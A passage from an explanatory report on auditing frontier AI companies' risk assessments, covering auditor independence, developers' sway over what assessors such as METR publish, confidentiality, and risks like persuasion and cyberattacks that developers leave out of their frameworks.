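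Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. If each of five auditors independently had a 10% chance of approving a rating that is too low, a company that could try all five and publish only the most favourable result would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting the rating approved.

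Developers can also influence what assessors publish. METR worked on gpt-oss-120b under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post. It did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published version. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its later post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can take such restrictions into account when an assessor discloses them, but not when a critical report is never published.

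Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information confidential. Access to a model's internal workings could make the model easier to steal or tamper with, and details of its training could help competitors copy it. OpenAI wanted the reference to its draft removed because it treats the content of unpublished drafts as confidential.

These reasons support limiting what assessors publish more than limiting what they see. The National Research Council read the Department of Homeland Security's full, secret bioterrorism assessment and published a critical review of it. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, such as letting a few auditors read sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public could then read a shortened report, and the board and sometimes regulators would receive the full one.

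### Risks that developers do not rate

If a developer does not rate a risk, the risk may get no threshold, no regular tests and no planned safeguards. Leaving it out can have much the same effect as rating it too low.

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 rated persuasion, meaning the use of models to change people's beliefs, on a scale from low to critical. According to Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit a framework limited to what the company defines as severe harm, and planned to deal with it through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

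In May 2026, OpenAI responded to legal duties in California and the EU by publishing a separate document that covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference. Maynard found little evidence that the danger had suddenly increased in the meantime, and attributes the category's return to regulators. He wrote the paper by reworking a draft from Claude Fable 5, a model made by one of the companies he examines, but readers can check the sequence of events against the companies' dated documents.

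Maynard argues that a risk is more likely to appear in a company's own framework if it is measurable, severe and easy to audit, and if managing it does not put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A severity threshold can exclude harms that are large only in total. Suppose a fraud campaign takes $2,000 from each of a million people, for a loss of $2 billion. That is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but 100 such campaigns would cost $200 billion and reach it. A developer that considered each campaign separately would leave the risk out of its framework.

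Developers can also leave a risk out of their assessments because the evidence about it is weak. Cohere excluded nuclear and radiological weapons, along with AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, partly because it considered the research on these dangers immature. OpenAI, by contrast, responded to uncertainty by rating ChatGPT agent High as a precaution. An auditor should ask Cohere whether it has evidence that the excluded risks are small, since a lack of good studies does not show that they are.

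Most of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied did not explain why they had left out particular risks, and none scored above 10% for looking for new kinds of risk. Comparing the companies' lists is an easy way to find omissions. Zvi points out, for example, that Anthropic's August 2026 report does not include cyberattacks among its main threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them anyway. OpenAI, by contrast, believes a model at its Critical cyber level could cause a catastrophe. An auditor who had both companies' reasons could check whether they disagree about the damage an attack would do or about how much damage counts as catastrophic.
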